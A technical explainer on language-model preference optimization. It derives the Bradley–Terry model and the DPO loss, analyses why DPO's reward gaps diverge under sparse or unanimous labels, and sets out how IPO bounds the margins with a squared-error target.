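# Preference optimization without the Bradley–Terry assumption

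## What does the Bradley–Terry model assume, and how does DPO use it?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers first train the model to imitate text, then adjust it using people's judgments about which of two responses is better. People find these comparisons easier than scoring responses on a scale. For some years, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model that scores responses in line with the judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) combined these steps into one. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss as simple as an ordinary classifier's. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as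 the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning baseline at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

Both methods assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians developed for chess tournaments and taste tests. Critics of DPO argue that the formula causes problems, above all where annotators nearly always agree, and they have proposed losses and training schemes that drop some or all of it. Judging those proposals requires knowing what the formula assumes and where DPO uses it.

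### One prompt, two responses

A language model produces two responses, y and y', to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. Annotators may disagree, so the quantity behind the data is p(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y'. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as an average over people. The dataset contains individual choices, often only one for a given pair, rather than these probabilities.

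With t responses there are t(t−1)/2 pairs, each with a probability of its own, and without some further assumption the choices on one pair carry no information about another. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between them. It gives each response a positive number w, its worth, and sets

p(y ≻ y') = w(y) / (w(y) + w(y')).

Multiplying every worth by the same constant changes nothing, so the model has only t−1 free numbers. Machine-learning papers write it with r = log w, which they call the reward:

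p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

The preference probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer y, a gap of 2.2 means 90%, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%.

Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and do better with two samples than with ten. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, treats the model as something to check against data. In one example, tasters compared four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons spread over five of the six possible pairs. A model with a separate probability for each pair fits such data perfectly. Bradley–Terry, with three free parameters, fit hardly any worse,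 with a test statistic of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, about what chance alone would produce. In his experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well, and where it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic the others lacked.

In another of his examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven of ten. The pooled choices showed little difference between the diets. Nearly all of the structure in the data came from the disagreement between the judges, which a single set of worths cannot express.

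### Where the logistic function comes from

Why this formula and no other? Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect more than twenty derivations. The one that says most about human choice goes through random utility, an idea that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. When a person looks at a response, the value they perceive is its true value plus an error:

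u(y) = r(y) + ε,

and the person picks whichever response has the higher u at that moment. The choice probability then depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, so that the chance of u(y) falling below a value s is exp(−e^(−(s − r(y)))). Write a = e^(r(y)) and b = e^(r(y')). The probability that y wins is the density of u(y) at s, times the chance that u(y') lies below s, added up over all s:

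p(y ≻ y') = ∫ a·e^(−s)·exp(−a·e^(−s))·exp(−b·e^(−s)) ds.

Substituting v = e^(−s) turns this into the integral of a·exp(−(a+b)v) from zero to infinity. The integral equals a/(a+b), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with worths a and b.

One reason to use the Gumbel distribution is that if a sensation is the largest of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. If the sensation is instead their average, its distribution tends towards the normal, and the same argument gives Thurstone's model, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic one. Nobody has established which account applies to annotators. For most of the field's history this hardly mattered because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data.

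The derivation also requires the errors to have the same spread for every response, which is easy to miss in the formula. A plain answer on which annotators broadly agree and a provocative one on which they split can differ in mean value, but not in error spread.

### The objective: reward with a leash

A language model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability π(y) to each possible response, is a policy. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

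E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departing. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it saw in training, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

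This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation, of the average under π of

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add to one. In terms of π\*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best policy is π\* itself.

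Suppose a reference policy splits evenly between two responses whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time, the same share of annotators who prefer it under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.1, the odds of picking it rise to e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. A small β thus makes the policy almost certain to pick a response that only a moderate majority of annotators prefer.

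### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF reads that solution from left to right: given a reward, find the policy. DPO reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

On its own this is of little use, because Z is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels:

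r(y) − r(y') = β·[log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π\*(y')/π_ref(y'))] = β·h.

The bracket h is the log-ratio margin: how much more the trained policy favours y over y' than the reference policy does, in log-probability. The product βh is the implied reward gap. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a human choice in terms of policies alone, p(y ≻ y') = σ(βh). What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Replace the unknown π\* by the model in training, let y stand for the response that the annotator chose, and minimise the average over the dataset of

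−log σ(βh).

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. DPO minimizes its loss to find the policy whose reward function makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

In the gradient, each comparison pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight of β·σ(−βh). At the start of training the model equals the reference, so h is zero and σ(−βh) is one half. This factor falls to about 0.05 when the implied reward gap, βh, reaches 3, but it never reaches zero.

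Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution does not rule out any rewards. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, so neither the data nor the objective can distinguish them. Within each family of such rewards, exactly one has the form β·log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. A real network cannot represent every policy, which is a separate restriction.

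Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe RLHF as making two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each response, and it relies on the reward model being accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second approximation by having no separate reward model, but it still depends heavily on the first. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods provably have the same optimal policy.

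### Three assumptions under one name

The term "the Bradley–Terry assumption" covers a scalar reward, a logistic link and a likelihood. Much of the argument over DPO is hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes the three.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per response, a scalar reward, accounts for every comparison. This makes preferences transitive. If most annotators prefer y to y', and most prefer y' to y'', then the rewards fall in that order, and most annotators must prefer y to y''. The model therefore rules out cycles in which each of three responses loses to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. The same is true if the preference probability is any other increasing function of the reward gap, not just the logistic function.

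The link function turns a reward gap into a probability. With the logistic function, odds multiply along a chain of preferences. If y beats y' by 3 to 1 and y' beats y'' by 4 to 1, then y must beat y'' by 12 to 1, or 92.3% of the time. Thurstone's normal link gives 93.5% for the same chain, and it would take a great many annotators to detect the difference. The choice of link has little effect for contested pairs but large consequences for one-sided ones. If y beats y' 99% of the time and y' beats y'' 99% of the time, then y'' should beat y about once in 9,800 comparisons under the logistic link and about once in 600,000 under the normal link.

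Finally, maximum likelihood is the rule for fitting the formula to data. It suits the logistic link, but either can be used without the other, because any link that yields probabilities has a likelihood, and Bradley–Terry probabilities can be fitted by squared error instead. With the logistic link, the maximum-likelihood fit makes each item's expected number of wins equal to its observed number. An item that won all its comparisons can meet that condition only with an infinite reward gap, a case that Bradley set aside as "not usually encountered in applications".

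A method can drop any of the three assumptions. Identity preference optimization (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, drops them all as claims about annotators, since it defines its goal on the preference probabilities themselves and fits the policy with a squared error. Unknown-link methods, such as those in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025), keep the scalar reward but drop the logistic link. They fit the policy either by ranking or by a likelihood that leaves the link free. Nash learning from human feedback drops both the scalar reward and the logistic link, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

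### When the assumption is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of choice and the process that produced the labels. Sometimes rewards exist, but the link function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities is not logistic. In other cases, no set of rewards reproduces the choices under any link function.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when the Bradley–Terry model holds and what fitting it returns when it does not. One sufficient condition is that, for each prompt, the winning response is drawn from one distribution and the losing response independently from another. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions. Comparisons made by pairing the output of a "good" generator with that of a "bad" one therefore satisfy the model by construction,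 but comparisons made by human annotators choosing between two samples may not.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood still converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Which model is closest therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

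When preferences form a cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit depends on which pairs are in the dataset. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, then by symmetry the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. If the dataset leaves out the pair of C and A, the model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C by 81 to 1, when C actually beats A by 9 to 1. In DPO, the fitted rewards determine the policy. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, training on the full dataset leaves each response at one third, while training on the smaller one produces a model that answers A 89% of the time and C about 1%.

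## Why does DPO push reward gaps towards infinity, and is Bradley–Terry to blame?

In October 2023, a few months after DPO appeared, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that DPO overfits its training data, most severely where annotators agree. When annotators always prefer one response, DPO drives the probability of the other to zero, however strong the penalty for departing from the reference policy. They attributed this to the Bradley–Terry assumption. Their mathematics is right, but much of the overfitting has other causes.

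### The argument from one pair

Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers y to y', and that the dataset contains enough choices on this pair to reproduce that share exactly. The average DPO loss on the pair is

−p·log σ(βh) − (1−p)·log σ(−βh).

Its derivative with respect to βh is σ(βh) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = p, which means

βh = log(p/(1−p)).

The implied reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, and dividing it by β gives the log-ratio margin h. The table uses β = 0.1, a common setting. Its last column assumes that y and y' are the only possible responses and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2.

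| Preference probability p | Implied reward gap βh | Margin h | Trained policy's probability of y' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.05 | 1 in 59 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.86 | 1 in a million |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 21.97 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 45.95 | 1 in 9 × 10^19 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

In every row but the last, raising β pulls the policy back towards the reference. At β = 10 and p = 0.99, the margin is only 0.46, and the policy picks y 61% of the time. At p = 1 the reward gap is infinite, and dividing it by β leaves it infinite, so the trained policy never produces y', however large β is.

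DPO is derived from a KL-penalised objective but loses the penalty because its derivation absorbs the KL term into the definition of the reward. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so a policy infinitely far from the reference is the optimal one for an infinite reward gap. Once the KL term is absorbed, β only multiplies the margin inside the logistic function.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to using the log-odds as a goal. They treat RLHF and DPO as special cases of an objective that maximises the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) minus the KL penalty. Here y comes from the policy, y' from the comparison distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function the designer chooses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both amount to setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)). On this scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.41, while raising it from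 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 2.31. Few developers would choose those weights deliberately. IPO replaces the log-odds with a bounded function.

They tested the argument on a toy problem with three responses and one recorded choice per pair. One response beat both of the others, and the runner-up beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the winner at every penalty weight they tried. They also report that a response that never wins ends up with probability zero. The dataset printed for that case contains only two opposite choices between the other two responses, which would give the third response no gradient, so the reported result must have come from data in which it lost at least once. This error doesn't affect the general point, which they expect to matter more in real data, where many responses appear once and lose.

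### A true model and too few labels

The logistic function never reaches 1 at a finite reward gap, so no Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards can describe annotators who all prefer y to y'. The last row of the table is therefore a case of misspecification. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also point to a case where the model may be exactly right. If p = 0.8, the true reward gap is log 4, or 1.39. A developer who asks one annotator about the pair records a preference of either 1 or 0. With a free parameter for each response, DPO then pushes the gap towards plus infinity 80% of the time and towards minus infinity 20% of the time, so it doesn't converge to 1.39 in either case.

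More votes help, though slowly. The chance that n independent annotators all agree is p^n + (1−p)^n:

| True p | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

At p = 0.8, three votes are unanimous slightly more than half the time. Otherwise they split two to one, and the fitted gap is 0.69 in one direction or the other, so the fitted gap is never correct with three votes either.

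The shortage is worst where preferences are nearly certain. With enough votes on a pair for the approximation to hold, the standard error of its estimated reward gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)). Reducing that error to 0.5 takes about 17 votes at p = 0.6, 25 at p = 0.8 and 400 at p = 0.99. A lopsided preference is therefore easy to detect, but measuring the size of the gap takes many votes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives an upper limit on DPO's estimation error that also grows quickly with the size of the rewards. It contains the factor e^(4R_max), where R_max bounds the size of the rewards, so doubling R_max from 1 to 2 multiplies that factor by 55. An upper limit can exaggerate the real error, but this one guarantees little accuracy when rewards are far apart.

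Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about the one-label case in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, then every policy that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every training pair, for any β above zero. Some of these policies give almost no probability to the preferred responses, because the loss constrains only the ratio within each pair. The assumptions are artificial, but Fisch and colleagues note that real datasets often have one or a few labels per pair, while the policy has billions of parameters.

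### Logistic regression on separable data

DPO on a fixed dataset is a form of logistic regression, which has no finite maximum-likelihood solution for some datasets. Albert and Anderson (1984) divided datasets into three kinds, which SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* calls complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap. Only overlap gives a finite maximum. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* quotes their definition of complete separation, in which some weighted combination of the predictors puts every observation in its correct group. Doubling all the weights in such a combination keeps every prediction correct and makes it more confident, so the likelihood rises with each doubling.

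In the Bradley–Terry model with a free reward for each response, a reward gap diverges whenever some group of responses won every recorded comparison against the responses outside it. Three responses with one choice per pair can produce eight sets of results. Six are rankings, which are all separable, and the other two are cycles, which have a finite fit with equal rewards. Even if annotators chose by tossing coins, reward gaps would diverge in three quarters of such datasets.

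When rewards are computed from predictors instead of being free parameters, whether a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of observations. Candès and Sur showed that logistic regression with normally distributed predictors switches abruptly from having a finite estimate to having none as this ratio rises, and Ye and a co-author extended the result to a wide range of models with binary outcomes. If the parameters outnumber the observations and the observations are linearly independent, the data are always separable, even with noisy labels, because the model can fit the noise.

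Training stops after a finite number of steps, so the rate and direction of the weights' growth matter. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights of a linear model grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. The direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the closest observations as far as possible from the boundary between the groups. Those observations come to dominate the gradient because the model has already fitted the others well. Their proof that the weights diverge also covers the loss for Thurstone's normal link, so replacing the logistic function in DPO with the normal one would not stop the reward gaps from growing without limit on separable data.

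The logarithm shows up in the smallest possible case, one pair of responses with a parameter each. Under gradient descent in small steps, the implied gap g = βh satisfies

g + e^g = 1 + 2β²t,

where t is now the number of steps times the learning rate. At t = 5,000, the margin h is 45.7 for β = 0.1 and 9.2 for β = 1. Training ten times longer takes the margins to 69.0 and 11.5. Very early in training the order is the other way round: at t = 1, the margin is 0.10 for β = 0.1 and 0.79 for β = 1. After roughly t = 50 the higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, but the margin goes on growing at either setting. Fisch and colleagues reach the same conclusion: β affects how fast training approaches the degenerate solution and cannot change where it ends.

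Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the theory to language models by approximating the policy as a linear function of its parameters near the starting point, which turns DPO into logistic regression. Each comparison's predictors are the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the dispreferred one. If some change to the parameters ranks every pair correctly, the maximum-margin result applies. They also measured how much each pair contributed to training. When they trained GPT-2 models on 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, the most influential tenth of pairs supplied about 11% of the total weight early in training and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the weight was already concentrating on a small subset of pairs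 within three epochs. These results show that the pairs hardest to fit gain influence as training continues, but not that the gaps were near infinity. In noisy data, some of those pairs are probably ones that an annotator labelled against the majority view.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on whether the choice model is to blame. It studies problems where the logistic model is true by construction. The labels are random draws from that model, with a constant amount of noise, and the parameters outnumber the observations. If gradient descent runs to convergence, its expected loss on new data still grows without limit, and its predicted probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. If it is stopped at the right moment, it recovers the true probabilities as the sample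 grows, for every problem of this type. For some of these problems, any method that fits the training labels perfectly needs exponentially many observations to classify nearly as well as the true model does, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

These results are for a linear model with normally distributed predictors, so they do not transfer directly to a language model. But they show that diverging gaps do not by themselves imply that the choice model is false, because here the gaps diverge even though the Bradley–Terry assumption holds exactly.

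### What keeps the gap finite in practice

Deployed models trained with DPO do not have infinite reward gaps, partly because the gaps grow slowly. In the one-pair example, raising the implied gap from 5 to 10 takes about 145 times as much training as reaching 5. Developers usually pass through a preference dataset only a few times, so most gaps stay far from any limit.

Early stopping also limits how far the parameters move, which is roughly what people expect β to do. Wu and colleagues compared the path of gradient descent with the solutions obtained by adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. For any smooth convex problem, matching points on the two paths differ in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The penalty gives the loss a finite minimum, so stopping early approximates a real constraint. However, the best stopping time in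 their theorems depends on the unknown true parameters, so a developer must choose it using held-out data. The same stopping time must also serve every pair. In a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues found that training degrades the preferred response faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough for those pairs leaves very different pairs underfitted.

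Parameter sharing matters just as much, and the argument from one pair leaves it out. Suppose a developer collects one label on each of 100 prompts. On every prompt, one response is polite and the other is blunt, and 80 of the annotators choose the polite one. With separate parameters for each prompt, all 100 gaps diverge, 20 of them towards bluntness. With one parameter for politeness, shared by all the prompts, the loss is

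−80·log σ(g) − 20·log σ(−g),

and its minimum is at g = 1.39, the true gap. The shared parameter has turned 100 single labels into 100 votes on one question. This is how a reward model or a policy can learn sensible probabilities from datasets that never ask two people about the same pair.

A large language model lies between the two cases. Training on one prompt changes its behaviour on others, but it also has enough parameters to memorise each pair. Sharing parameters therefore delays the divergence but does not necessarily prevent it. The model may learn the common tendency first and the individual exceptions later, which is why sharing and early stopping work well together. Conflicting labels on exactly the same pair do prevent divergence for that pair. If four annotators choose y and one chooses y', no parameter values can fit all five labels, so the loss for that pair is lowest at a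 finite reward gap. Two similar pairs with opposite labels offer weaker protection, because a sufficiently flexible model can tell them apart.

A large margin is also less extreme than the odds in the first table suggest. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments the model produces one at a time, so a margin of 30 spread over 300 tokens changes the relative probability of each by about 10%. A large margin also doesn't mean that the policy favours the preferred response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as a smooth version of a loss that pushes the policy's log-probability gap above the reference policy's. If the reference gives the dispreferred response a log-probability 40 higher, a policy with a margin of 30 still favours that response by 10. At β = 0.1 the implied reward gap is then 3, and the gradient has shrunk to about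 a tenth of its starting value. Finite training can therefore leave some preferences unlearned while exaggerating others.

### Does a separate reward model help?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF avoids the worst of this because its reward model underfits. When the recorded preferences are all 0 or 1, the reward gaps that fit them best are infinite, but in practice training stops short of them, and developers often regularise the reward model as well. The second stage then maximises a finite reward, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so on their account it loses this protection.

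This benefit cannot come from having two stages alone. The reward model trains on the same labels with the same logistic loss, and if it is flexible enough, its rewards diverge too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove in an appendix that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when Bradley–Terry is false, as long as the reward-fitting loss has a finite minimum. They add that condition to exclude infinite rewards. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) addresses the same overfitting problem in separately trained reward models. After each epoch, its algorithm moves the recorded labels towards the model's predicted probabilities, which keeps rarely seen comparisons from producing extreme rewards.

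Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference data, then used a squared-error loss to train the policy so that its implied reward gap matched the reward model's. The policy stage needs no reinforcement learning and is nearly identical to DPO apart from its target. Any real-valued reward model supplies a finite target, so the policy loss no longer keeps falling as the implied gap grows. The target can still be large, and a reward gap of 20 would make the policy almost deterministic at β = 0.1.

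They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a strong reward model as an artificial annotator and chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. Distilling the reward model performed about as well as DPO on data without this length bias and significantly better on biased data, particularly with an added "pessimistic" penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference.

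The results only partly support the regularisation claim. Distillation did not help on unbiased data, as it should have if underfitted rewards were the main thing DPO lacked. One likely reason is that Fisch and colleagues selected the policies on a validation set and tuned β for DPO, so DPO already had some protection. The reward models also had more than minimal training, since 3,000 steps of 64 pairs amount to about six passes over the data.

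The pessimistic penalty works differently, and they also tried adding it directly to DPO. The penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference might produce. For a single pair with a unanimous label, a reference that gives both responses equal probability, and both β and the penalty weight at 0.1, the margin settles at about 2.65, and the policy picks the winner 93% of the time. An explicit penalty can therefore limit how far the policy moves from the reference without a separate reward model.

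Reward models may have other advantages unrelated to infinite gaps. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when only a few features determine the true reward, a separate reward model can learn it from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs. DPO has to express the same reward through the policy's probabilities, which can hide its simple structure. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO receives unlimited data from a true Bradley–Terry model and still lowers the expected reward below its starting value. The policy in that example has too few parameters to represent the optimum, so the policy DPO learns depends on how often each pair appears in the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward in the same example. RLHF beating DPO is therefore weak evidence about overfitting,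 because the two methods also differ in what the policy has to represent.

### Model, likelihood or sample

We can separate the causes by changing one part of DPO at a time, using a pair with p = 0.8, a single recorded choice in favour of y, and a separate parameter for each response.

| Change to DPO | Fitted reward gap (true value 1.39) |
| --- | --- |
| No change | infinite |
| Thurstone's normal link replaces the logistic link | infinite |
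| Squared error between σ(βh) and the label replaces the likelihood | infinite |
| Unlimited labels on the pair replace the single label | 1.39 |
| One shared parameter covers many such pairs | 1.39 |

In this case the small sample causes the failure. Bradley–Terry holds, and enough labels, or enough sharing between pairs, would recover the right answer. Maximum likelihood makes the error extreme because it fits a win probability of 1 to a single observed win. Squared error on the probability also pushes the gap towards infinity, because σ(βh) approaches the label of 1 but never reaches it. For the gap to stay finite on a single label, the loss needs a minimum at a finite gap, which can come from an explicit penalty or from a finite target for the margin, as in IPO.

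If annotators are unanimous, more labels make no difference. The choice model is then at fault, since it cannot assign a probability of 1 with finite rewards. But Thurstone's model has the same defect, as does any link function that approaches 1 without reaching it. Exact unanimity is probably rare across a large population of annotators, if only because people misread and misclick. Agreement of 99% or 99.9% is more plausible, and at those rates the Bradley–Terry gap is finite, though large.

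The remaining objection is to log-odds as a goal, and neither more data nor early stopping resolves it. If a developer knows that p = 0.99 and that Bradley–Terry holds, the optimal policy under both DPO and RLHF has a margin of 46 at β = 0.1. This margin is not a result of overfitting, because it is optimal under the objective itself. A developer who thinks it is too large can raise β, which also weakens what the model learns from contested pairs, or choose an objective that gives near-certain preferences less weight.

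## How does IPO bound the gap, and what does it optimise instead?

In IPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced the log-odds of winning a comparison with the probability of winning it. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect even when annotators are unanimous. The change also means that training maximises a win rate against a particular set of opponents instead of an average reward.

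### The general objective

ΨPO is their name for the objective with an adjustable function Ψ, of which the log-odds are one choice. It maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy and y' from μ. The number τ is the penalty weight, which DPO's formulas write as β. Define g(y) as the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over responses y' from μ. The objective is then the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward, so its solution has the same form:

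π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ).

If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of p(y ≻ y') are r(y) − r(y'), and averaging over y' gives g(y) = r(y) minus a constant. Only the constant depends on the comparison distribution, and it does not affect which policy is best, so the optimum is the one that RLHF and DPO share.

IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, Ψ(q) = q. Now g(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, which social choice theorists call the Borda score, after an eighteenth-century voting method. In a dataset it corresponds to the share of a response's comparisons that it wins, the definition that *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses for pairs sampled from μ. Writing B(y) for this score, the IPO optimum is

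π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(B(y)/τ).

Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). That factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

### From the objective to a squared error

For every pair of responses, the optimal policy has the log-ratio margin

h = (B(y) − B(y'))/τ.

A developer who knew the Borda scores could train the policy by minimising the squared error in this equation. But real datasets contain individual choices, and most responses appear in too few of them to estimate their scores.

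Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the single choices are enough. Let I be 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 if the annotator chose y', and minimise the average of (h − I/τ)². For any one pair this looks wrong, because the average of I is p(y ≻ y') and not the difference between two Borda scores. It works because the margin is itself a difference, h = f(y) − f(y'), where f(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When one expands the two squared errors, both contain h², and the terms without h do not affect training. Only the cross-terms need to agree. With single choices, the cross-term is

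E[(f(y) − f(y'))·I] = E[f(y)·B(y)] − E[f(y')·(1 − B(y'))] = E[f(y)·(2B(y) − 1)].

With Borda scores it is

E[(f(y) − f(y'))·(B(y) − B(y'))] = 2E[f(y)·B(y)] − 2E[f(y)]·E[B(y)].

The average Borda score, E[B(y)], is 1/2 because every win for one response is a loss for another. Substituting this value turns this expression into E[f(y)·(2B(y) − 1)] as well.

Each recorded choice supplies two terms, one with the chosen response first and I = 1, the other with the rejected response first and I = 0. If h now stands for the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, their average is

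½·[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2τ))². Every comparison has the same target margin, 1/(2τ). The gradient raises the margin when it is below the target, as in DPO, but lowers it when it is above the target, which DPO's gradient never does.

### How far the margins go

If a share p of annotators prefers y, the average loss on the pair is

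p·(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1−p)·(h + 1/(2τ))²,

and its minimum is at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, a vote for y has a target of 5 and a vote for y' has a target of −5, so three votes to two average out at a margin of 1. The Borda scores give the same answer. With two responses and uniform μ, y scores 1/4 + p/2 and y' scores 3/4 − p/2, a difference of p − 1/2. (With only two responses, any other μ that includes both gives that difference too.)

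| Preference probability p | DPO margin, β = 0.1 | IPO margin, τ = 0.1 | IPO margin, τ = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.05 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.86 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.9 | 21.97 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.99 | 45.95 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Comparing DPO and IPO at equal values of β and τ exaggerates the difference between them. Near an even split, the log-odds rise four times as fast as the probability, so IPO at τ = 0.025 treats contested pairs almost exactly as DPO does at β = 0.1. The methods diverge only as agreement approaches 100%. IPO's margin stays finite there, but it can still be very large. With a margin of 20 and a reference policy that splits evenly, the trained policy produces the losing response about once in 485 million attempts.

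IPO is no better than DPO at estimating a preference probability from one label. Suppose p = 0.8 and the dataset contains a single label. At τ = 0.1 the correct margin is 3, but the fitted margin, with a free parameter for each response, is 5 if the annotator was in the majority and −5 otherwise. IPO limits the size of this sampling error but doesn't remove it. *VPO* (2024) makes the IPO target depend on how many annotators voted each way, which requires a dataset that records the votes.

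### When the loss matches the objective

The proof requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution μ, since otherwise the cross-terms generally differ. It also requires μ and the reference policy to give positive probability to exactly the same responses. Under these conditions, the loss has a single minimum, at π\*.

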